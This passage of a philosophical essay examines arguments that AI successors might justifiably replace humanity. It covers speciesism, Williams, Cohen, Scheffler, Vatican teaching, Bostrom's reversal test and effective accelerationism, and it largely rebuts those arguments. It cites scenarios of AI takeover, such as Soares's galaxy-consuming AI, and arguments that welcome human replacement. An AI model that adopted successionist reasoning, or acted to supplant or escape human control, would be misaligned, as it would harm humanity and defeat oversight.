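Shiller suspects that our attachment to our own species is a bias like sexism or racism. Peter Singer made this charge famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), using the word "speciesism", which he credited to Richard Ryder. The book defines it, as quoted in *Science and Speciesism*, as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species. Singer compares species with race. A racist cares less about someone's pain because of her skin colour, which has nothing to do with how much the pain hurts. Species is just as irrelevant, so equal pains deserve equal concern, whoever feels them. Singer still thinks killing a person is worse than killing a mouse, because killing is worse when the victim is self-aware and can see itself as living through time. An artificial mind could have both features, and then by Singer's test its life would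 matter as much as ours.

This doesn't mean that the artificial mind should replace us. Parents can believe that a foreign child's pain matters as much as their own child's without concluding that they should have stayed childless so that a happier family could have their house. To get from Singer's principle to Shiller's conclusion, we also have to count the well-being of people who don't exist yet and try to bring about as much of it as we can.

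Larry Page, who thought of digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution, called Elon Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Page had said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. Musk had replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. The New York Times reported their argument, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the report in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

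Page's charge of speciesism doesn't fit what Musk reportedly said. It isn't prejudice to object to others because they plan to kill you. Page also seems to have assumed that the winner of a competition deserves to win it. Grey squirrels have displaced red ones across most of England, but that doesn't show that they deserved to. Musk would have been a speciesist in Singer's sense if he had also objected to a peaceful replacement by better minds purely because they weren't human.

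### Are humans any kinder?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, poses a related challenge to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible. Many of them are drawn to total utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the total well-being in it, whoever enjoys it. Barnett points out that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid strike, would leave other minds in our place. If those minds were conscious, a total utilitarian would have no built-in reason to prefer humans to them. There might also be far more of them, since AI populations could grow quickly while human ones have begun to stagnate. A utilitarian who fears the takeover therefore needs a further reason to expect the AIs' future to be worse than ours.

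Barnett doubts that humans are kinder than AIs would be, which is the usual reason for thinking that replacing humanity would be a loss. Humans run factory farms, which make vast numbers of animals miserable for the sake of cheap meat. He doesn't expect moral arguments to change people much, and he thinks what people want to consume shapes the world more than their moral values do. He grants that AIs could be even more callous, but says humans have set a low standard.

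Factory farming shows that humans can be very cruel to creatures that can't speak up for themselves, but it is little evidence about AIs. Humans also campaign against these farms, and they have had some success, including a European ban on barren battery cages for hens. Whether a mind can be happy is also a separate question from whether what it wants is good. The emperor Nero's feelings mattered, but nobody would want a galaxy to be run according to his wishes.

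Barnett claims only that we can't assume humans would be kinder. If we can't tell, that looks like a reason to wait and find out, because replacement would be so hard to undo. He answers that the same rule would have meant delaying the industrial revolution. But people were still around to correct the industrial revolution's mistakes, and they eventually passed laws against child labour, whereas humans couldn't reverse their replacement once they had died out.

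### Williams on loyalty to one's own kind

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, argued that caring specially about human beings needs no further justification. He thought the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. Human beings matter to us, and we can say so without claiming that they have any cosmic importance. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how clever or self-aware they are.

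Williams thought that favoring humans differs from racism. Racists who had to defend their views relied on other claims, usually false ones about intelligence, whereas "It's a human being" works as a reason without such support. He admitted that this doesn't prove the preference justified, but argued that Singer's alternative, self-awareness, has no better foundation. If self-awareness matters because we value it, then humanity matters for the same reason. His opponents could answer instead that the world is simply better with self-aware creatures in it, but Williams suspected that this brings back the universe's point of view.

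The bioethicist Julian Savulescu rejects this choice. He says that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and that its badness gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams, replying that if such reasons exist, there might also be one to care about humanity. That is possible, but it is much easier to see why a burn is bad for the person burned than why the human species deserves special concern from everyone.

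Williams was also suspicious of the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who feels everyone's suffering equally and whom some utilitarians use to correct our biases. He thought that anyone who really felt all that suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that the observer would feel everyone's happiness too. Grau doubts that happiness would much console someone in such torment. He may be right, but an impartial person needn't feel what everyone feels, just as a judge can pass a fair sentence without feeling every victim's pain.

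Williams's essay ends by imagining benevolent, reasonable visitors from space who have more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, and he thought the resisters could appeal to loyalty to their species as a genuine ethical idea. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011) reports that he thought the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?" Singer answered that he was on the side that does what is right. Savulescu conceded that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

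Singer's answer assumes that loyalty can't be part of what is right. The mother who saves her own child first is surely doing nothing wrong, though she may not push the other child under. Humans who go on having human children don't harm anyone in that way, because the artificial people they could have created don't exist. The coal example shows that this argument is incomplete, but the argument does suggest that loyalty is enough to make it permissible to keep having human children, which Shiller hardly denies.

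Loyalty is still partial to one's own kind, and the visitors or an AI could be just as loyal to theirs. Loyalty also may not count against every artificial heir. Savulescu imagines that half of the people we know turn out to be made of silicon, and expects that we wouldn't mind much. Grau agrees, and explains that by "human" we ordinarily mean something closer to "one of us" than to a genetic code. If so, artificial people who grew up in our families and shared our lives might become human in that sense, and loyalty would then be a reason to protect them too.

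### Cohen on keeping what we have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping something valuable even when we could replace it with something of greater value. Suppose a donor offers a town a finer cathedral if it will demolish the one it has. A woman who was married there might object because of what the building means to her, which Cohen calls personal value. A man who has never seen it might also object because it is a particular valuable thing, and a better building would still be a different one. Cohen calls this particular value. He also thinks that we should accept some things as given, an idea close to religious and humanist arguments from dignity.

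Personal value gives reasons only to those with a special tie to the thing valued, but particular value could give a reason to anyone. A visitor from space with no loyalty to us might still think it a pity if humanity disappeared, just as people who will never see a blue whale want blue whales to exist. Cohen's argument also works if we grant everything Shiller assumes about the successors, because it doesn't depend on their being worse than we are.

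It is less clear how strong this reason is. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes Cohen's bias as "non-absolute", so enough extra value could outweigh it, and a world of people with near-perfect lives would add a great deal. Shiller could also satisfy much of the bias with his small human communities. A few thousand people on an island would preserve the species, though probably not the World Cup, opera or most of the world's languages.

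In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) compares three explanations of why it is bad to destroy a valuable thing even if something better replaces it. He prefers the one he calls object-affecting, which says roughly that the destruction is bad for the thing destroyed, and creating something else doesn't make up for that. This is easy to accept when someone murders a person, but harder when a species dwindles by choice, since no member of it need lose anything and it isn't obvious that a species has interests of its own.

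### Scheffler on the people who come after us

Samuel Scheffler argues that the lives we lead now depend on future people more than we realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that a collision will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many of them would lose heart, even though their own lives would be no shorter. A scientist, for example, might stop looking for a cancer cure that would take decades to find. Scheffler also thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last. In a passage that Torres quotes, he lists some of what would vanish with us, from graceful dancing to hilarious jokes.

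*Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review in The New Atlantis of a book by Adam Kirsch, applies a similar thought to planned extinction. Kirsch writes that if we knew our species would disappear in fifty years, the projects that give our lives meaning "would become absurd". The reviewer adds that somebody would have to keep everything running until the end, and asks why anyone would bother.

If that is right, Shiller's fifth premise is doubtful, because extinction would be bad for the people living through it even if nobody attacked them. Shiller replies that the last humans would have their artificial children for company. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, goes further, arguing that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly by giving us what he calls a collective afterlife, in which human-like lives continue after we die.

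How far this helps depends on the project. A mathematician who leaves a proof unfinished needs someone who can finish it and enjoy it, and an artificial mathematician would do, but the cancer researcher needs patients who can get cancer. A woman who learns her grandmother's lullabies may want to sing them to human grandchildren, while another may be just as happy with artificial ones. Danaher's argument also supports having artificial offspring, which people can do while still having human children. *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) similarly combines the two aims, and accepts that avoiding human extinction may be more useful than producing digital heirs.

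Scheffler's point gives each of us a partial reason to want humanity to continue, because our own projects depend on it. It also gives outsiders an impartial reason, since anyone who counts human well-being must count the despair of people whose work has lost its point. But the impartial reason is only as strong as that despair, and would disappear if people in some later century grew up content with artificial descendants. Shiller would also weigh the unhappiness of a few generations against a utopia that might last forever.

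### Caring about other minds as a reason to wait

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that we have to choose between humanity and other minds. They say they care about the welfare of any mind, whatever it runs on, and that people should build superintelligence someday. They oppose building it soon because they expect it to kill everyone and then make poor use of the universe. They think it might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to create other happy minds. Soares tells a story about an AI that burns the Earth and every alien civilisation it can reach for fuel, then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that never repeat and that nobody is there to watch. Someone who hopes for a universe full of strange civilisations shouldn't give absolute power to a mind that would destroy all the others.

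This reason is impartial, since even someone who felt no loyalty to humans could share it. But it rests on a forecast about the machines people would actually build, whereas Shiller assumes that the successors would be conscious and good. Against his argument, it shows only that we shouldn't hurry, because anyone who wants good successors should want people to spend as long as it takes to learn how to make them.

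Waiting would also delay whatever good the successors might do, but the loss may be small. One of Barnett's critics estimated that each year of delay loses about one part in ten billion of the resources that our descendants could eventually use. At that rate, waiting a century would lose about one part in a hundred million, which would be worthwhile if it made a good outcome even slightly more likely. Barnett replies that nobody has shown that we can predictably affect the very distant future at all, and that the benefits of caution may disappear over time. If he is right, though, the benefits of replacement may disappear too. Shiller's case is strongest if the utopia lasts for ever, and much weaker if we can count only on the next few generations, most of whom would otherwise have been human.

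## Human dignity: religious and humanist objections and the transhumanist reply

Some people would object to a project of surpassing humanity even if it were perfectly safe. Suppose engineers could guarantee that a superintelligence would never hurt anyone, and that people would keep having human children for as long as they liked. Most of the objections to Shiller's proposal would no longer apply, because humanity would not end. A critic could still say that the engineers had treated human beings as a rough draft, which is wrong, or at least demeaning, whatever the consequences.

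### Babel and Jerusalem

The most prominent recent critic of this kind is Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical, a letter setting out Catholic teaching, is about AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers. Ten days later, the Vatican bulletin *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced the encyclical and gave its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence".

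Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, opens with a choice between constructing "a new Tower of Babel" and building a city. In Genesis, the people of Babel plan a tower reaching heaven to make a name for themselves. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their ruined walls together, each group repairing its own stretch. Leo puts this choice ahead of whether to accept or reject technology, according to *Leo's First Encyclical*, on the Catholic site Where Peter Is. Both stories involve ambitious construction, so he can't be objecting to ambition itself. The builders of Babel were wrong because of what they wanted the tower for, whether or not it lasted.

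Leo does not tell engineers to stop. He calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" in one of his headings, and he presented the letter alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. But he denies that AI is morally neutral, and his concerns do not depend on whether it could kill everyone. People who call a technology neutral usually mean that only its users can do wrong with it. If Leo is right, a company makes moral choices before it has a product, including what to build, who will control it and how much to pay the people who label the data. As Where Peter Is reports, he criticizes those workers' wages and the use of child labor to mine minerals for the hardware. He also wants independent audits and ways for people to appeal decisions made about them using algorithms.

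Leo discusses the wish to surpass humanity under a separate heading, on transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists want people to be free to overcome their biological limits, while posthumanists hope for descendants who are no longer human. Leo worries that a culture of efficiency tempts people to see themselves as projects to optimise rather than as creatures made for relationships. He also thinks failure can be good for us in a way it can't be for an algorithm, whose errors only need fixing. For example, a man who has lost a friend by lying may become honest because of it.

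Leo agrees with the transhumanists that human beings should become more than they now are. They disagree about whether we can improve ourselves this way or have to receive the improvement. A later heading in Leo's letter mentions an authentic "more than human", which he finds in grace, the help that Christians believe God gives people to become holy.

### What the Vatican thinks machines lack

Leo's letter followed a more philosophical note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, during Pope Francis's last months. *Antiqua et Nova* distinguishes intelligence as AI research uses the word, where a machine counts as intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them, from human intelligence, which belongs to the whole person.

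The Vatican takes part of its account of human intelligence from Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reason, which works through an argument step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly. A student might check every line of a proof and only later see why the theorem had to be true. Human intelligence is also bodily, because on the Catholic view body and soul form a single nature, and we normally know things through our senses. We learn with and from other people, and knowing what to say to a grieving friend is a form of intelligence too. Human beings also want the truth for its own sake, delight in it and ask where everything came from.

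The Vatican concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but does not have "the ability to think". Elsewhere it says more cautiously that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Some of its reasons could weaken as the technology changes. It points out that AI lacks a body and a personal history, but a robot that had spent ten years learning its way around one family's house would have something like both. The Vatican would presumably still deny that the robot could think, because it believes that human understanding requires a soul, a claim no experiment could settle.

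Even if the Vatican is right, the distinction doesn't show that building powerful AI is wrong, or that it is safe. Chess programs beat grandmasters whether or not they think, and Häggström's argument about extinction depends only on machines being good at getting results. The distinction does count against the successionists, because if machines can't know, love or enjoy anything, there would be nobody to inherit the planet from us.

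The note is also fairly encouraging about building. The Vatican sees science and technology as a way to work with God in perfecting creation, and it cites the command in Genesis to "till" and "keep" the earth. Tilling the earth means improving it, not making people obsolete. The note treats AGI and superintelligence as hypothetical, and says some people fear they would eclipse the human person while others welcome the prospect. It judges any technology by whether it serves people and the common good.

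It would be risky to rest human worth on a list of things machines can't do, because each new machine might shorten the list, and newborn babies can't do most of the things on it either. Leo avoids this problem. Where Peter Is reports his view that dignity is a gift from God and doesn't depend on a person's capacities, so no machine could outrank a baby by outperforming her. Someone who doesn't believe in God will need another foundation, such as Williams's loyalty to humanity. And if dignity doesn't depend on capacities, it is hard to say how anyone would know whether God had also given it to a conscious machine.

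### Sandel on gifts and Fukuyama on human nature

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, thinks that people can appreciate life as a gift without believing in a giver. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he objects to the desire for mastery in parents who choose their child's genes. He rejects the usual complaint that they restrict the child's freedom, because no child chooses her own genes. He thinks good parents accept that they can't order a child to specification, an attitude that he, following the theologian William May, calls "openness to the unbidden". He also fears that choosing genes would weaken solidarity. Successful people have a reason to share with others when they know that their talents were luck, and they might feel less obliged if their parents had paid for those talents.

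Sandel does not object to curing a sick child. But leukaemia is as unbidden as a talent for music, so we can't use the idea of a gift alone to decide which parts of nature to accept. We first have to judge which parts are good. The philosopher Frances Kamm disagreed with Sandel, arguing that wanting mastery need not be a vice if someone wants it only as a means to something worthwhile.

His argument is awkward to apply to AI. An alignment researcher who tries to settle a machine's values in advance seems to resemble the parent choosing a child's traits from a genetic catalogue. Sutton, who wants us to let new minds develop as they will, is more open to the unbidden than most of his critics. But he extends this openness only to minds that don't exist yet, and shows much less appreciation of existing ones.

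The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a shared human nature. If we ignore a person's looks, class and talents, he thought, we are left with some essential quality, which he called Factor X, that deserves a minimum of respect. He thought of it as a whole that includes reason, moral choice and the human range of emotions, rather than as any single ability. He feared that biotechnology could alter this whole, and that if rich families bred themselves into a superior kind, people might stop believing in equality.

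Fukuyama paid much less attention to AI. Joseph Noel Walker's interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* introduces it as a subject on which he had said little. By 2026 he had changed his mind and regarded AI as a threat to humanity's existence. He gives his reason in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*: "We are going to delegate ...".

Delegation is an old theme in his work on bureaucracy. A transport minister can't inspect every bridge, so she lets engineers decide which ones to close. She needs them because they know more than she does, but for the same reason she can't easily tell whether they are deciding well. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, would put everyone in the minister's position, with subordinates that work far faster than any engineer.

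In 2002 Fukuyama feared that people would change themselves. His newer fear is that they will delegate too much to machines, which they could do without changing at all. This fear is mainly about disaster, so a perfectly reliable machine would remove most of it. But some humanists would still think that people who no longer decided anything had lost part of their dignity, and AI executives who promise to protect human agency seem to take this concern seriously.

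### Samuel's call for a new humanism

Sigal Samuel, who attended Faggella's New York symposium for Vox, opposes the successionists but is dissatisfied with the usual answers to them. When successionists say a more valuable species should replace us, she asks to whom it would be more valuable. She thinks value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us", which is close to Williams's view. But she also thinks the successionists are right to ask what our species should become, and that humanists have avoided the question.

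Samuel gives Leo's appeal to "the pressing duty to remain profoundly human" as an example of an inadequate answer. She takes it to mean that we may use technology to cure diseases but not to augment ourselves, and replies that human beings have always changed. The diet that came with farming reshaped our jaws, and algorithms are now reshaping our attention. Telling people to stay human doesn't help someone who is offered a magnetic implant that adds a sixth sense, or a chip that lets others read his mind, decide which changes are worth having. She quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the older formulation "the naive version of humanism". Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024) describes human beings as creatures who continually make themselves, so for her the important question is who does the making.

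Samuel is a little unfair to Leo. She says the common pro-human response locates our value in certain fixed traits, but Leo denies that our dignity depends on our capacities. He also has an answer to what we should become, though only Christians are likely to accept it. Samuel's practical complaint is stronger, because knowing that dignity is a gift would not help a government decide whether to license the brain chip.

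Her own argument also has a gap. People have always changed, but that doesn't show that any particular change is good, and our jaws changed without anybody choosing it. This is partly why she wants a positive vision and worries about who will supply one. She points out that several of the technologists drawn to successionism also want to escape democratic governments, through space colonies or private cities. A few people could then decide what humanity becomes without asking the rest.

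### One ideology or several?

Samuel discussed with the podcaster Sean Illing how successionism borrows from religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a broader claim of this kind in "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper. They argue that the people racing to build AGI and many of those who warn that it could kill everyone share one ideology. Their acronym stands for seven movements:

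| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should be free to overcome biological limits |
| Extropianism | An optimistic, libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s |
| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence is coming, and people should help to bring it about safely |
| Cosmism | Intelligence should spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | The community around Yudkowsky, which studies clear thinking and AI risk |
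| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Improving the very distant future is a moral priority |

Gebru and Torres argue that the same people appear in several of the movements. Yudkowsky, for example, was active among extropians and singularitarians before he founded the rationalist community. Gebru and Torres also trace the movements to eugenics, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. They think the members share a picture of utopia in which superintelligence lets posthumans spread among the stars, and that both the enthusiasts and the worriers neglect the harm AI does now. They recommend that engineers give up on AGI and build systems for specific tasks, which they can test properly.

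James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the acronym, already in circulation, turns rival movements into a conspiracy. A nurse who hopes medicine will slow ageing is a transhumanist, but she needn't care about colonising galaxies. Some effective altruists campaign to pause AI, while accelerationists campaign against any pause. The link to eugenics is weaker evidence than it may seem, because eugenicists sterilised people by force and most transhumanists want each person to choose. Gebru and Torres think free choices could still add up to a society that ranks people by their genes, which is possible but would need separate evidence.

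The claim of a shared utopia is better supported. Yudkowsky and Soares do want people to build superintelligence eventually, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a future that many people would find hard to recognise as human. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his 2017 blog post "The Merge", in which he guessed that we would either be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or merge with the machines. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) A year earlier, he had told The New Yorker that the extreme version of merging was uploading our brains to the cloud, and that he would love that. Truthdig concludes that even Altman's good outcome would mean the extinction of our species.

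That goes too far, because he also said that a merge might just mean becoming close friends with a chatbot, and people who upload themselves might leave many others behind. But he claimed, more troublingly, that any future without a merge will have conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". If he is right, building the AI turns the merge from a choice into something people can't safely refuse. Someone who values human dignity could object to that even if everyone ended up happy.

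### Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity

Bostrom answered Fukuyama and similar critics in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He thinks they fear that becoming posthuman would degrade the people who did it and that posthumans would threaten everyone else.

Bostrom points out that the gifts of nature include cancer, dementia and a capacity for cruelty, so being natural is no reason to keep something. Critics of enhancement often cite Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that transhumanists want to do the opposite of what the novel's rulers do, which is to use biology to stunt people, for instance by damaging embryos so that they grow into docile workers.

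He also separates two meanings of "dignity". One is moral status, the basic respect we owe everyone equally. The other is a kind of excellence that varies from person to person, such as the composure of someone who bears great pain without becoming bitter. Posthumans could have the first kind without taking it from anyone else, just as men kept their votes when women gained theirs. They might have more of the second kind than we do if they had more self-control and compassion.

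Bostrom takes the second fear more seriously. He grants that enhanced people could oppress others, but says that laws already protect the weak from the strong, and that modern societies include people of very different abilities. He adds that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, since we often live past 80 and can talk to people on the other side of the world, yet we haven't lost our dignity.

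Leo could accept much of this. He too thinks that our moral status doesn't vary with our talents, and he objects to the attitude of people who treat themselves as projects. Bostrom could answer that someone who practises the violin every day, or prays for patience, is also working on herself. It is hard to see why the same attitude would become demeaning when she takes a pill.

His appeal to law is weaker. Laws restrain strong people because even the strongest man has to sleep and can't fight the whole police force. Laws offer less protection as the difference in power grows, and a superintelligence might differ from us much more than any enhanced human would.

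### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that many objections to enhancement come from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are just because they are that way. The economist Jack Knetsch found a simple case of this bias when he gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random, then offered to let them swap. About nine in ten of each group kept what they had.

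In a 2006 paper, Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to detect this bias. Suppose a safe treatment would make everyone slightly more intelligent, and a critic says that the overall result would be bad because cleverer people would invent deadlier weapons. The test has four steps:

1. Consider the opposite change. The government could make everyone slightly less intelligent by adding a little lead to the water. The critic thinks that this would be bad too.
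2. She now believes that a little more intelligence and a little less would both be worse, so the present level must be better than any level near it.
3. This would be a remarkable coincidence unless something keeps intelligence at the best level. Evolution doesn't seem to do so, because it favoured whatever left the most descendants among people who lived in small bands and were often short of food.
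4. She therefore owes an explanation. If she can't give one, we have some reason to think that she prefers the present level merely because it is the present one.

Shiller reasoned in the same way when he said that it would be strange if humans already had exactly the right amount of hardship.

The critic may reply that any change is disruptive and risky. Bostrom and Ord accept that this can be a good answer, and offer a second test, the double reversal, to check whether it is. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove is about to make everyone less intelligent, so people take a permanent treatment that cancels its effect. Years later the poison starts to wash away by itself, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless the government adds more poison. Hardly anyone would want the government to do that. If the critic would also let the poison wash away, she can't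 have thought that the higher level of intelligence was so bad in itself.

Both tests are about consequences. Sandel objects to the parents' attitude rather than to how the child turns out, so he could hold his view without predicting any bad result. Cohen openly defends a bias in favour of existing things, so showing that he has this bias is hardly an objection to his view.

### Applying the test to AI

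The reversal test works well when AI would change people themselves. A brain implant that improves memory is much like the treatment for intelligence. The test can also work for delegating decisions to software. Banks already let software block suspicious card payments. Someone who opposes any further delegation, but wouldn't want clerks to check every payment again, must think the present balance is about right, and she should be able to say why. A critic who would welcome less AI than we have now passes the test immediately, since he isn't defending the status quo.

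The reversal test works badly for the decision to create a superintelligence. None exists at present, and an objector thinks that one would be worse than none. Applying the test would mean considering a change in the opposite direction, but there can't be fewer than none. Nor is it suspicious to think that the best number of something is zero, since most people think that about nuclear wars.

A defender of the test could instead measure how capable the best AI is, because that can go down as well as up. Someone who is happy with today's systems but opposes superintelligence would then have to explain why. She can answer that people can correct a machine only while it is weaker than they are. But that answer is about safety, so it doesn't help a critic who would object even to a perfectly safe superintelligence. He has to say what would be demeaning about it. The existence of something better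 at thinking doesn't seem to be enough, since people still enjoy chess decades after a computer beat the world champion.

The test also depends on who gets the benefit. In Bostrom and Ord's example, the woman who takes the treatment becomes more intelligent herself. If a company builds a more intelligent machine, she becomes no more intelligent and may have to compete with it for work, so she could consistently want the treatment and oppose the machine. Doctors could also try the treatment on a hundred volunteers first and stop if something went wrong, whereas people might not be able to stop the first superintelligence.

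## Progress as a duty: effective accelerationism and Buterin's alternative

Effective accelerationists argue that people have a duty to speed up technological growth, AI above all, and that those who slow it down are doing harm. This is a stronger claim than most defenders of a new technology make, which is that its makers are doing nothing wrong. The movement, known as e/acc, began in 2022. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared online that July under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who, according to the podcast Bankless, founded the AI startup Extropic.

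The movement soon gained a much richer ally in Marc Andreessen, who helped write one of the first popular web browsers and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that advancing technology is one of the most virtuous things people can do, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He names Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints" and lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign "against technology and against life".

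### What they took from Nick Land

Both texts borrow from Nick Land, a British philosopher who argued in the 1990s that capitalism is a kind of machine intelligence that is assembling itself out of human societies and will eventually leave humans behind. Verdon and his co-author credit him with seeing capitalism as a form of intelligence. They look forward to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the opening of Land's 1994 essay "Meltdown". Andreessen takes the term "techno-capital machine" from Land and uses it for the way markets and inventions feed each other.

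Land did not think this machine would benefit humans. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", he wrote in "Meltdown". Andreessen leaves this out and claims that the machine "works for us". He also doesn't share Land's later contempt for democracy. Verdon and his co-author are closer to Land. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into non-biological bodies so that it can spread to the stars, but they are cheerful about it. If machines replaced everyone and filled the galaxy, Andreessen would presumably be appalled, while Verdon might count it as a success.

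### The argument from physics

Verdon and his co-author offer a reason to serve growth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on an online forum, calls it the core of the movement. It has four steps:

1. When an outside source of energy keeps driving matter, the matter tends to settle into forms that capture the energy and give it off as heat.
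2. Life is such a form, and intelligence, companies and markets are better still at finding energy to use.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
4. We should help to bring those futures about.

The first step comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the process dissipative adaptation. He built on a theorem by Gavin Crooks that compares a process with the same process run backwards. Roughly, if a small system gives off an amount of heat Q to surroundings at temperature T, then

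probability of the process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(Q/kT)

where k is a constant of nature. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. England's idea is that light or chemical energy keeps jostling a mixture of molecules, and some arrangements absorb a lot of it, change shape and give it off as heat. Such changes are hard to undo, so the mixture may gradually ratchet towards arrangements that are good at absorbing that kind of energy.

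This is an interesting hypothesis about how life began, but it doesn't establish the third step. Crooks's theorem compares a process with its own reverse rather than with other possible futures. The outcome also depends on the starting point and on how fast each change can occur. A stack of firewood would give off plenty of heat if it burned, but it can sit in a shed for decades. Sunlight has fallen on the Moon for more than four billion years without producing life.

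Even if the third step were true, the fourth would not follow. A litre of petrol releases over 30 million joules, nearly all of which ends up as heat, whether it drives an ambulance to hospital or burns in an empty field, but only the first use saves a patient. To reach their conclusion, Verdon and his co-author need a further premise, such as that whatever the universe tends towards is good. Larry Page's appeal to cosmic evolution had the same gap. A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to nourish younger living things. In *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, a commenter suspects that a hard-core accelerationist would see love and friendship as a human rebellion against the universe's true goal of increasing entropy.

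Verdon could rely on a better premise, that consciousness is good and growth will produce more of it. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends him against the charge that he doesn't care about consciousness, and he and his co-author do want consciousness to spread to the stars. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think without feeling anything, because conscious minds would outcompete them. Any successor that won that competition would then pass Faggella's first test. But they give no evidence that conscious minds would win, and bacteria have flourished for over three billion years, apparently without feeling anything. If they are wrong, the growth they want us to serve could end in a world without consciousness, something like Soares's unwatched puppet shows.

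### The argument from markets

Andreessen's main argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who asked in 1945 how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and factories worldwide start using less of it, though few of their managers know about the mine. A central planner would have to find out what every factory could use instead. Andreessen concludes that central planning is doomed and calls the market "a discovery machine".

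Verdon and his co-author reach a similar conclusion from biology. They cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who proved that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, one growing by 10 per cent a year and the other by 30 per cent. The industry grows by 20 per cent in the first year. The faster firm then makes up more of the industry, so the industry grows by 20.8 per cent in the second year. If both firms had grown by 20 per cent, the rate would have stayed the same. Regulators who make firms more alike therefore slow this kind of improvement. Verdon and his co-author add that when one authority decides for everyone, its mistakes affect everyone.

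These are good reasons to oppose a government that picks a single approach to AI and forbids the rest. But Fisher's "fitness" only means success at growing, and a firm that sells addictive painkillers may grow fastest. Selection also works by letting some experiments fail while others survive. When a restaurant closes because it poisoned its customers, its rivals learn to store food more safely, but if one company's AI killed everyone, no rivals would be left to learn from the mistake.

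Prices also give a company little information about harm to people outside the deal. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". But innovators can also bear only a small share of the harm they cause. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, even if its product does $20 trillion of damage. It might therefore take a gamble that seems worthwhile to its shareholders despite terrible risks to everyone else.

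In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) find this trust in markets more worrying than the movement's trust in technology. They accuse accelerationists of wanting to manage a twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. They argue that companies in an economy that aims at endless growth will train AI to pursue growth too, perhaps at humanity's expense. They want societies to treat AI as a commons, cap the resources it uses, and prefer tools that help people over agents that act on their own.

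They are right that competition tempts companies to cut corners, but other systems have the same problem. The Soviet Union had no shareholders to please, and it still hid a flaw in its reactors' control rods from Chernobyl's operators. Whoever set the cap on resources would also face Hayek's question of how to know enough to set it well.

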